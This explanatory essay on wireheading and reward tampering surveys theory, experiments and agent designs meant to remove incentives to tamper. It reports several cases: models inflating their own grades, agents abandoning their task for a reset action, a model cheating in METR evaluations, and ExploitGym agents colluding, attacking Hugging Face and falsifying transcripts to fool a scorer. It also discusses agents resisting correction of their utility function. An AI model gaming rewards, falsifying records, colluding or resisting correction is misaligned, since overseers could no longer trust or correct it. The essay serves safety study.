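The cleaning robot covers its camera because it chooses actions by the reward it expects from them. Most real systems learn their behaviour in training rather than having that rule written into them. Training uses reward, but the resulting system might not seek reward at all. Most doubts about wireheading in practice stem from this possibility.

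### What reward does during training

Many robots and language models learn by a policy-gradient method. A neural network takes in the interaction history h and gives each possible action a probability. The system takes an action a, a reward r arrives, and the training program adjusts the network's weights θ. In the simplest version, the adjustment is:

Δθ = α × (r − b) × ∇ log π(a | h)

Here π(a | h) is the probability the network assigned to the action the system took, and ∇ log π(a | h) is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. The baseline b is a running average of past rewards, and α is a small number that scales the adjustment. The adjustment makes the action more likely in similar situations if the reward was above the baseline, and less likely if it was below.

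Reward enters the formula only as a multiplier. The network need not receive r as an input, and the formula doesn't require it to represent or predict reward. The main objection to the wireheading argument, summarized as "reward is not the optimization target", builds on this by claiming that reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. The robot was presumably processing information about dirt, brushes and corners when it earned its rewards, so training strengthens its habits of finding and removing dirt. The formula includes a term for covering the camera only if the robot has actually covered it.

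Training selects for systems that earn high reward, but these need not be systems that pursue reward, because pursuing anything that always accompanies high reward works just as well. Suppose a robot is rewarded when its camera picture shows a clean floor. If the picture looks clean exactly when the floor is clean, a robot whose goal is clean floors earns as much as one whose goal is reward, and training favours neither. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their goal. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will converge on the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that it keeps trying every action in every situation. This is unrealistic for a robot in a real house, where some actions would make it fall down the stairs.

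The objection also applies to a robot that already values clean floors and has worked out what covering the camera does. It can foresee that covering the camera would bring reward while the floor was dirty, and that the training program would then strengthen its tendency to cover the camera at the expense of cleaning. The floors would end up dirtier, so the robot leaves the camera alone.

Steven Byrnes argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that even a planning agent is generally trying to do something other than maximise its reward signal. His agent learns a model of the world and an estimate of how much reward to expect from different situations. It can't get true rewards for situations it only imagines, so it plans with its own estimates. A simple learning rule corrects these estimates using the prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected.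 When the error is positive, the rule raises the value of whatever the agent was representing at the time. The agent then plans towards the concepts that have gained value. For a robot, these might be clean floors, full dustbins or the owner's smile.

The reward signal itself could be one of those concepts. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, wanting more reward if other things are equal, from a strong one, wanting only reward. He thinks nearly everyone has the weak drive but almost nobody has the strong one, and he expects much the same of agents that learn in this way.

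Whether a system develops a drive to tamper with its reward depends partly on timing. If the learning rule credits events slightly before the prediction error, the reward signal comes too late to get much credit. The drive also depends on which concept the system learned first. A robot that learned early that a clean floor brings a reward of 1 comes to expect that reward, so its prediction error is zero. When it later learns about the memory cell that stores the reward, that concept predicts rewards equally well but gains no value, because no prediction error remains.

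This protection seems to last only while the two concepts make the same predictions. If a cloth falls over the lens while the floor is filthy, the robot expects a reward of 0 and receives 1, and a clean floor can't explain the difference. The learning rule may then attribute the reward to the cloth. So even on Byrnes's account, whether the robot learns to tamper with its reward depends a good deal on what accidents happen during training.

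An agent with no interest in reward could still attack the reward process. Byrnes expects a planning agent that understands the learning rule to sabotage it by default, because the rule might change what the agent values. The owner would see the same damage as from wireheading, but this isn't wireheading because the agent isn't trying to raise its reward.

### How a system might come to want reward

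The formula can also produce systems that track reward closely. A contributor to the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that the slogan fails even for policy-gradient methods because of meta-learning, in which training produces a network that itself learns as it runs. Cohen's video-game agent, for example, has to work out from its early points what each new game rewards. If its network receives those points as input, the computations that lead to rewarded actions are computations about reward, and by the objection's own logic training will strengthen them. This removes one reason for thinking that a network would never represent reward, although a network can use reward as evidence without valuing it.

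Language models complicate this further because, before they receive any reward, they learn to predict a vast amount of human text, including descriptions of graders, test suites and reinforcement learning. A language model can therefore think about what the grader will reward before its first reward arrives, whereas a robot trained from scratch has no reason to think about its reward early in training. If thoughts about the grader precede high-scoring answers, training can reinforce them.

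*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system could come to tamper with its reward even if it never did so, or thought of doing so, during training. People may watch it too closely then for it to get the chance. Later, it learns how computers carry out reinforcement learning, including that a high number went into a certain memory location each time it satisfied a request. That number may now look like the real source of its success. If it can write to the location itself, it no longer needs to satisfy requests. Bengio and colleagues compare the system to a bear cub that does tricks for fish but can take the fish from the trainer's hand once it is fully grown.

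Bengio and colleagues call reward tampering the uniquely correct way for the system to generalise from its training, because tampering brings the maximum reward at every step, whereas doing the task brings reward only when the system succeeds. But this is correct only for a system that already wants reward. They assume that a trained agent goes on trying to maximise the rewards it expects, which the objection denies. A robot that values clean floors could learn where its reward is stored and treat that as just a fact about its wiring. The argument seems strongest for a system whose goal is still ambiguous, such as one that tries to do "whatever went well before". Such a system has to decide what "well" meant, and taking it to mean the stored reward number fits every training episode.

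One of their own examples fits the objection better. In a video game, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level anyway. Bengio and colleagues use the case to show that a system can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, and they class reward tampering as the same kind of failure. But the agent kept going to the place where it had been rewarded before instead of following the reward, which is consistent with the objection's account of training. The agent was far too simple to reason about where its rewards came from, though, so the example doesn't settle what a more capable one would do.

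Good behaviour so far can't settle whether an AI system seeks reward. Bengio and colleagues expect a capable reward-seeker to behave well until it could prevent people from shutting it down. If they are right, the absence of tampering is weak evidence against reward-seeking in systems that can plan this way, though it is stronger evidence in systems that can't.

### Systems that training rewarded for tampering

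Experiments described as wireheading can support three different claims. The first is that a system tampers because training rewarded it for tampering. The second is that it tampers in an unfamiliar situation because the opportunity is obvious. The third is that it seeks reward as a goal and tampering is one of several ways to get it. A system with that goal would look for opportunities nobody had shown it, whereas a system that has learned a single trick may only repeat that trick.

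In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, David Africa and Hans Ting tested language models that set their own reward. They first prove that such a set-up favours manipulation. The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that in every state the agent can take a manipulating action with an expected reward of 1, while no task action brings more than some limit m, which is below 1. As before, γ is the factor by which each step of delay shrinks a reward. Manipulating forever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). An agent that does the task for one step and then behaves as well as possible gets at most m + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by at least 1 − m, whatever γ is.

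The algebra is sound, but the result depends mostly on the assumptions that manipulation loses the agent no reward, works immediately, is always available and is never detected. The robot's cover doesn't meet these assumptions, because it takes three unrewarded steps.

A model that grades itself does meet the assumptions. Africa and Ting trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news story in one sentence. In the control condition, the reward was an external score. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the third, the model's grade was the reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts, so comparing them isolates the effect of using the model's grade as its reward. Each training run lasted 500 rounds.

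When Llama's own grades set its reward, its reward on the summaries rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries it reached about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when it wasn't, so using the grade as the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation. On film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer, inflation was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward and near zero or below when it wasn't. Models that inflated their grades did not always give up the task, as Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right.

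The figure of 0.55 probably exaggerates how overconfident the models were. The external score for summaries measures how many words and phrases they share with a reference summary, and a decent summary can share few of them. A model that gives such a summary a high mark may be grading by a different standard. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two self-grading conditions, because both use the same external score.

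The result follows almost directly from the formula given earlier, which Africa and Ting used. A grade of 1 brings an above-average reward, so the adjustment makes that grade more likely, along with whatever answer came before it. The models didn't have to discover a hidden channel or form any view about reward. The experiment supports the claim that training can reinforce tampering, for two small models and a very simple kind of tampering. Africa and Ting note that the models exploited their grades only when the reward gave them an explicit incentive, and that a more capable model might inflate its grades for other reasons, such as influencing whether people deploy it.

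### When tampering pays less than the task

The proof covers cases in which manipulation yields more reward than doing the task. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a safeguard that limits the reward from manipulation so that the task always yields more, and found that agents still abandoned the task.

Metoyer's agent moves around a small grid. Its main task is to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps, and it earns a reward of almost 1 if it gets there quickly. It also has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step until the agent relieves it. The agent's drive D is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. At each step the agent also receives a second reward, called the satiation reward, which equals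 the fall in its drive and is negative when the drive rises.

Over an episode of T steps, the satiation rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

Everything in the middle cancels. Because D_T can't be negative, no behaviour can earn more than D₀, which is 0.75.

Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs to zero. This is input tampering, because the reward function takes the needs as its input. The first reset can give a reward of 0.75, but later resets add no net reward because they only restore what the agent lost as its needs grew. For example, if each need grows by 1/160 per step and the agent waits 16 steps before it resets again, each need reaches 0.1 and the drive reaches 0.03. The agent loses 0.03 as the drive rises and gains 0.03 when it resets.

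Solving the task earns much more reward than failing it. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each of two tasks and found that, with the reset available, the best route that solved the task earned at least 1.46 after the usual discount for delay. Behaviour that failed the task could earn at most 0.75. The best route uses the reset once or twice and then goes to the goal.

The trained agents did not do this. They solved the main task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset and in 2 of 80 with it. In the other task, fetching a ball from behind a locked door, they succeeded in 20 of 20 runs without the reset and in 0 of 20 with it.

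These agents did not press the reset compulsively, as Olds's rats pressed their lever. An agent that picked at random among its seven actions would press it on about 14% of steps. In the main task, the median share of steps spent pressing it was 6% or 10% when needs grew slowly, depending on a detail of the training algorithm, and 27% or 19% when they grew faster. The agents' other choices were also close to random. Metoyer therefore prefers to say that the algorithm failed to learn the task, not that it learned to tamper.

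His explanation, which he didn't test, is that a nearly random agent presses the reset often enough to keep its needs low and collect most of the 0.75 without learning anything. He thinks the frequent small rewards from resetting then keep the agent from learning from the rare reward for reaching the goal. Nearly all the agents reached the goal by chance at some point. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had begun to learn how to get there before their success declined.

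He also charged agents for each reset, in the version of the main task where needs grew slowly.

| Price of each reset | Runs that solved the task | Median share of steps spent resetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |
| No reset available | 20 of 20 | Not applicable |

A penalty of 0.1 for using the reset was enough for all 20 agents to solve the task, although they learned more slowly than agents with no reset. Before the test, Metoyer had predicted that about 17 would still use the reset at least once per episode and only about 3 would solve the task, but only 7 still used it. In a simplified version of the grid, the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty rises above about 0.011, so the agents' behaviour changed somewhere near the point where resetting stopped being worthwhile. He tested no penalties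 between 0.01 and 0.1.

Agents in the main task also did worse with a satiation signal they could fill themselves than with no such signal. With the task reward alone, they solved the task in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the satiation reward raised this to 20 of 20, but also adding the reset, which let agents fill the signal themselves, cut it to 1 of 20.

The study covers two small tasks and one learning algorithm, in essentially one configuration, and the agents could always reach the reset. A true reward maximiser would have solved the task, so these agents weren't pursuing reward as the wireheading argument describes. Yet removing the incentive to abandon the task didn't stop them from abandoning it. Showing that tampering wouldn't increase reward therefore gives less reassurance about a trained system than about an ideal reward maximiser.

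### From practised tricks to new opportunities

In both experiments, agents had hundreds or thousands of chances to tamper during training and were rewarded when they did. It would be more worrying if a system went on to tamper in ways it had never practised. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 study by Carson Denison and colleagues, gave an early sign of this. Metoyer summarises it as showing that language models trained in environments with exploitable rewards could generalise to tampering with their own reward. Bengio and colleagues cite it more cautiously, as evidence that models are capable of weak forms of reward tampering in scenarios that researchers engineered, and they describe the attempts as unsuccessful. The study showed that reinforcing small exploits might lead to larger ones, but not that models without such a history would look for their reward process.

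More recent evidence comes from models that companies use or sell. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR counts a success as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the evaluation or used a strategy that the task ruled out. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In some cases it found out about tests that it wasn't supposed to see, and in another it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

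The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts. If it counts them as failures, the time horizon is about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate is above 270 hours. If it excludes them, too few of the long tasks remain for a precise estimate, and the result is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

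METR's examples are reward hacking but not clearly wireheading, because a model that reads the answers does not alter the scoring program. They are still evidence about motive. The evaluation did not train the model or reward it for a high score, so its cheating must have come from dispositions it already had. The model may have been repeating a habit that earned reward in training, or trying to satisfy a grader it assumed was there. METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of a task can also change how often a model cheats.

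METR found it reassuring that the cheating was so visible, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if later models cheated much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Another limit of the evaluation is that OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.

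### The agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an AI system can exploit a given weakness in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the attack was aimed less at stealing answers than at learning how the benchmark's scorer worked.

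Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way. The benchmark's creators estimate that roughly 30 to 40% of the target programs have this problem. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct final answer to any task without doing the task. But they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained the answer improperly. So they organised joint projects to make the tasks easier, to fool or alter the scorer, and to falsify the records. As far as Wijk and colleagues understood, OpenAI had not implemented the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

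Tampering with records is much closer to wireheading than reading a hidden answer is, because it aims to change the process that produces the score. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records. Agents had deliberately falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although all the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. Some agents also tried to change older records by editing or deleting the copies they could reach, while recognising that a scorer probably wouldn't use those copies. The investigators saw no successful change to the real transcripts after the fact, but they couldn't rule one out. By mid-July, the agents had not found a general way to get past the scorer.

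Wanting a passing score explains much of this, but not all of it. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own task to gather information for the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score would have no obvious reason to do. But agents recruiting others for these experiments often looked for those with little budget left, and told some of them that they had no score left to lose. Wijk and colleagues also report that agents joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training some models to collaborate might explain the cooperation, but the investigators did not pursue this possibility.

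The agents were mainly trying to deceive the automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In every case the investigators saw, agents that reasoned about falsifying their transcripts were thinking of the scorer. They often stated their intentions explicitly in their reasoning and seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read it.

These conclusions rest on records that the agents had reasons to alter. Wijk and colleagues worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, a day after agents gained access that probably let them edit or delete messages. Wijk and colleagues think significant changes are unlikely, because the deletion attempts they saw had failed and the agents had little reason to make more, but they can't rule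 them out. They estimate that their transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board during the main week.

There was also far too much material for three people to read, so the investigators left most of the analysis to other AI agents. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. They made errors that the investigators sometimes missed for a while, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. These problems have little effect on the broad finding that many agents tried to cheat a scorer, but they make the judgments about why the agents did it less reliable.

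### Tests for reward as a goal

A system that tampers with its feedback isn't necessarily seeking reward. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes an example. Companies often train a language model against a reward model, a second network that learns from people's judgments of the first model's answers. If they keep updating the reward model with judgments of new answers, the language model influences the feedback that will train it. A bias in its answers, such as favoring a particular brand, can then get into the reward model and grow stronger. This corrupts the reward function, but it promotes the bias rather than the pursuit of reward, and it can happen even if the model doesn't know it is in training.

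Conversely, a reward-seeker can look perfectly well behaved. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that pursues the grader's approval acts just like one that pursues the intended task. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, train a model further on synthetic documents so that it believes the grader rewards one behaviour while users or developers want another. They then measure how often the model adopts each behaviour.

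Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI found that the tendency to side with the grader generally increased during reinforcement learning. They also tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to hack its rewards. Behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33% in the unmodified model and 86% in the reward-hacking version.

This is the most direct evidence here that training can make a model respond to reward as such, and it fits badly with a strong reading of "reward is not the optimization target". The models changed their behaviour when only their beliefs about the grader changed, which a fixed habit of doing the task would not explain. The unmodified model responded much less than the one trained to hack, so the result fits better with the weak drive that Byrnes describes, in which reward is one consideration among several. But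 the experiment measured whose preferences a model follows, and a model can follow its grader's preferences without trying to take control of the grader.

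## Agents designed to have no reason to tamper

Everitt and colleagues don't expect locks or encryption to protect the cleaning robot's reward program indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way round most defences. They and several earlier theorists instead change what the agent maximises, so that it would gain nothing by tampering with the program.

These designs assume an agent that compares possible futures using an explicit objective, which its designers can replace. For systems that lack an explicit objective, such as language models trained with reward, the designs describe a possible goal for training but not how to achieve it.

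### Judging the future by today's reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem, while designing Gödel machines. These are theoretical agents that can rewrite any of their own code, including the code that calculates reward. His 2007 solution was current-RF optimisation, in which the agent scores simulated futures with its current reward function (RF).

Let k be the present step and m the last one. As before, Θₜ is the setting that determines which reward function the machine runs at step t. A standard agent maximises the expected value of

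R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ)

and a current-RF agent maximises the expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ)

The standard agent's action at step k can change every Θ in its sum, so it may be able to raise the total by changing them. The current-RF agent's sum contains only Θₖ, which was set before it acted, so no action can change it, even though a different Θₖ might give the agent a higher score.

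Everitt and colleagues give a small example of feedback tampering. An expert has truthfully told an agent that the user wants diamonds, and the agent has time for two more actions. It can search for a diamond, which succeeds one time in four, pick up a rock, which always succeeds, or ask a fool, who always says that the user wants rocks. It earns a reward of 1 each time it gathers what the latest feedback says the user wants. Two searches earn 0.5 on average, while asking the fool and then picking up a rock earns 1, so a standard agent asks the fool. An agent that judges future outcomes by its current feedback gives the rock a score of 0 and searches for diamonds.

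Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, tested the idea on learning agents in a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid. As in the puzzle game Baba Is You, words on the grid set the rules, and a player can change the rules by pushing the words. Diamonds earned reward at the start, but the grid held more rocks than diamonds. The standard agent soon learned to push the reward word and then collect rocks. The current-RF agent left the word alone. It collected less reward than the standard agent but was much better at gathering diamonds, the intended task.

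The current-RF agent learned one function that predicted how many rocks would end up in the goal area and another that did the same for diamonds. At each step it maximised whichever of the two matched the reward description then in force, so if it had pushed the word by accident, it could have switched to rocks. This design requires what the experimenters call query access, the ability to find out what the reward function would give for a situation the agent has only imagined. That is easy to arrange when the reward depends on a count of rocks or diamonds, but harder when it comes from a person's opinion of a finished piece of work.

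The experiment covers only reward-function tampering, because the agent could push the word but could not falsify the counts of rocks and diamonds it learned from. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter thought that designers could convert most model-based learning algorithms to this objective fairly easily, and that algorithms without a model of the world might be harder to convert. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues still described the next step as developing practical, scalable algorithms and testing them where tampering is possible.

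### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

To have no reason to tamper, an agent must use its current reward function and also predict what it would do after a change to that function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can replace their own utility function at any step. The utility function, which serves as the reward function here, gives each history a number between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves, and a bug in the text interface lets it type a command that makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens.

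"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" compares three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent evaluates each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function and assumes that modifying itself won't change how it acts later. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it predicts how modifying itself would change its later actions.

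Suppose the cleaning robot could rewrite its program to give a reward of 1 for every picture, and that the rewrite took no time away from cleaning. The robot would then have no reason to clean, and only one picture in ten would actually look clean. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, the three kinds of agent value rewriting the program and leaving it alone as follows.

| Kind of agent | Value of leaving the program alone | Value of rewriting it |
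|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic robot expects 1 at every step, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 after discounting. The ignorant robot expects to keep cleaning either way. The realistic robot expects 0.6 for the current step and then 0.1 per step from a successor that doesn't care about dirt.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove the general versions. A hedonistic agent can do no better than to rewrite its utility function, because rewriting brings the highest possible total. An ignorant agent is indifferent to rewriting itself, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts out acting optimally, every later version of itself will also act optimally by the original utility function. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of changing itself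 and judges them by its current utility function. For the ignorant agent, the "only if" describes a risk, since an agent that doesn't mind rewriting itself may never do it.

"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" acknowledges that the good performance of realistic agents is nearly tautological, because performance here means expected utility under the original utility function, which is what those agents maximise. It is less obvious that the result holds for every optimal policy. Hibbard had proved only that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, which is also true of ignorant agents.

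The proof assumes that the agent knows which actions will change it and how, and that a modification affects the agent's later observations only through its later actions. The proof doesn't cover input tampering. A realistic chess agent won't rewrite its utility function, but the theorem doesn't rule out that it will alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

### When the reward function needs correcting

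A realistic agent protects whatever utility function it starts with, even a wrong one. If its owner tries to correct the function, the agent predicts that its successor will pursue a different goal, which counts as a loss under its current function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that such an agent may also stop itself from learning if learning would change its utility function, and from exploring if exploration would lower its expected utility.

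Another version of rocks and diamonds, in which each agent's best behaviour is calculated rather than learned, shows the problem. The reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the user's square, the function is corrected to give +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Two other squares hold the values of a rock and a diamond, and stepping on either one switches its value between −1 and +1. A standard agent sets both values to +1 and collects everything. A current-RF agent that plans for changes to its reward function avoids all three squares and gathers rocks.

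Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative agent that ignores future changes to its reward function when it plans. It chooses each action as if its current reward function would also determine all its later actions. It therefore has no reason to touch the two value squares or walk around the user. The user's correction goes through, and the agent gathers diamonds from then on. Planning this way can waste effort, for instance when the agent hauls rocks to the goal area and later has to clear them out to make room for diamonds.

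This is essentially the ignorant agent again, but its indifference to changes in its reward function, which looked like a defect in 2016, is now the reason to build it. An indifferent agent will let people correct its reward function, but it will also let an accident ruin it. Whether to build one seems to depend on which is more likely, a bad accident or a reward function that was wrong from the start. When the target is human values, a wrong reward function seems more likely. The name "ignorant" is slightly misleading, because an agent can know about a change and still ignore it when planning.

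Even this agent has a motive to tamper unless certain conditions hold. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read the function, for example, this agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate.

An agent that ignores future corrections can't prepare for them, but two other variants can. In direct learning, the agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. In the grid, this agent goes to the user as soon as possible to find out what she wants. A counterfactual agent works out what reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there, and then maximises that function. Neither agent can gain by steering the feedback towards an easier goal. Both may still have an incentive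 to get more information, and Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could do so by forcefully interrogating the user.

Direct learning also needs designers to supply a formula for how feedback depends on what the user wants. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't check the formula against it. The usual formulas assume a roughly rational user, so they describe corrupted feedback poorly. The counterfactual agent can learn from experience how its user responds, but it may disregard a genuine correction that she wouldn't have made in the imagined history. A designer can combine the approaches by building an agent that learns in one of these two ways but doesn't resist changes to the learning process, so that its user can switch the learning off if it goes wrong.

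All of these variants address reward-function tampering, including tampering with feedback. A robot built on any of them could still cover its camera if its reward function depends only on the camera image.

### Dewey's value learner

Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 giving agents a utility function over interaction histories instead of a reward signal. In the simplest version, the agent has one such function and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The agent itself applies this function when it plans, much as a current-RF agent does, so it has no reason to rewrite the function.

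Dewey's value learner is for designers who aren't sure which utility function is right. *Value learners & wireheading*, an online post about his proposal, explains that the agent has a probability for each candidate function, and a rule for updating those probabilities from its history. If h is the history so far, its value for an action a is in effect:

V(a) = Σ P(h′ | h, a) × [Σ P(U | h′) × U(h′)]

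The outer sum is over every future history h′, and the inner sum is over the candidate utility functions U. The agent scores each future using the beliefs about utility it would hold in that future.

The post illustrates this with a drone that has to bring a man a sandwich and doesn't know whether he is at home or at work. If the two places are equally likely, a correct delivery is worth 1 and checking where he is subtracts 0.1, then flying to either place without checking is worth 0.5. A drone that judged everything by its present, undecided utility function would value checking first at 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so it would not check. Judged by the beliefs the drone will have after checking, the same plan is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

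The value learner scores the future with future beliefs, but it differs from the hedonistic agent because those beliefs follow from the history by a rule that its designers chose in advance. The hedonistic agent can write whatever it likes into its utility function. The expression in square brackets depends only on h′, so it is a fixed utility function over histories. The value learner is therefore a history-utility agent with a rather complicated utility function, and it would gain nothing by rewriting that function.

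If the rule lets people's answers determine the utility function, the agent may still have a reason to influence those people. *Value learners & wireheading* suggests testing a design by imagining that the agent has a magic button that rewrites human brains. If pressing the button has positive expected utility, the design has a problem, even if the agent's job is only to flag pictures of the number nine. One remedy is to have the agent predict people's answers with a model in which its own actions can't affect those answers. The model would be false, and the post calls this "a sort of weird doublethink", but the agent would expect to gain nothing by pressing the button.

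Input tampering also remains possible, as it did for Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent with its delusion box. Histories contain actions as well as observations, so a utility function could in principle give a robot no credit if it has raised a cover. But the designers would have to recognise that action in a long list of motor commands and pictures.

The value learner considers every possible future, so nobody can run it as defined on a realistic problem. Approximating it with an agent that looks N steps ahead gives that agent a reason to modify itself. It will want to look only N − 1 steps ahead at the next step, then N − 2, and so on, so that its later selves don't sacrifice anything within the original horizon for something beyond it.

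### Valuing the modelled world

When the robot covers its camera, its history records the arm movements that raised the cover as well as the spotless pictures that follow. An agent with Hibbard's model-based utility function (2012) uses this history to infer a model of the world. It then applies its utility function to that model, so it evaluates the floor in the model rather than the floor in the picture.

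Everitt and colleagues restate the idea as a reward R(B; Θ), where B is the agent's belief state, a summary of everything in its history that helps it predict what comes next. Observations affect the reward only by keeping the beliefs accurate. Under the earlier reward, a robot with 20 steps left expected 17 from covering the camera and 12 from cleaning. Under this one, it predicts that the family and the dog will keep bringing in dirt while the camera is covered. If the floor would be clean a tenth of the time without any cleaning, covering the camera is worth about 2, and cleaning is still worth 12.

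Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give a short proof. They divide the state of the world into the condition of the agent's sensors, d, and everything else, w. If the utility function u depends only on w, the value of an action a is

V(a) = Σ P(w | a) × u(w)

and d drops out. The agent has no motive to alter its sensors unless doing so changes something else that it values. If u depends on the sensors slightly, by at most some small amount ε, then the value of an action is within ε of what it would be with honest sensors.

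The proof depends heavily on u ignoring the sensors. A sensor and the number it reports are both part of the world. If the utility function is computed from that number in the agent's model, the agent will wirehead just as a reward maximiser would. Applying a utility function to a model of the world therefore prevents wireheading only if it is the right function, applied to the right part of the model.

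Finding the part of the belief state that represents the floor could be difficult, because a neural network's belief state is a long list of unlabelled numbers. Retraining can also change what the numbers mean. One version of a model might represent 90% confidence that the floor is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and the next might use (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses the first number would then give more reward when the agent believes the floor is dirty. An agent that foresees this may resist having its model retrained, just as a realistic agent resists having its utility function corrected. Ignoring future changes when planning removes that incentive too, but somebody still has to update the reward function to match the model.

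The agent's beliefs can track the floor only if its observations sometimes reveal it. Everitt and colleagues address this with a third version of the grid, in which the agent sees four squares at a time and can stick pictures of diamonds on its own lens. If it tries to add a fifth picture, they all come off. Because the view can clear again, an agent that learns to predict its observations has a reason to remember where the real diamonds are. A camera cover that can never come off would be a harder case, because no later picture would depend on the floor and a model that learns only to predict pictures could stop representing it. A reward function might avoid this problem by giving reward only when there is clear evidence that the floor is clean, provided the robot can still produce such evidence.

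In his own defence of the design, Hibbard writes that he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because his model of the world predicts that the drug would stop him caring about his health and his wife, and he cares about them now. This seems to be at least as much an argument for judging the future by one's present values, which is a separate feature of the design. He accepts that the agent needs an accurate model, but thinks that agents without one will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair reply about gross errors, but it is less reassuring about an agent whose model is good enough for ordinary life and wrong about one well-made illusion.

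Model-based utility is the only one of these designs aimed directly at input tampering. Designers would have to combine it with current-RF optimisation to also remove the motive for reward-function tampering. Everitt and colleagues argue that the two are compatible, but their case is theoretical, and they leave future experiments to determine how hard belief-based reward functions are to design and train.

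### Reward as evidence

Hibbard's agent needs a utility function, which is harder to provide than a reward. Everitt and Hutter propose value reinforcement learning to keep the convenience of reward. Their agent uses reward to learn the true utility function, rather than maximising the reward itself.

Their agent has two sets of beliefs. The first, B, is the usual kind of prediction: B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of receiving reward r there. The second, C, is about utility. C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function, and C(r | s) is the total probability of all the candidate functions that give s the value r. In other words, C(r | s) is how likely an honest judge would be to award r. The value of an action is

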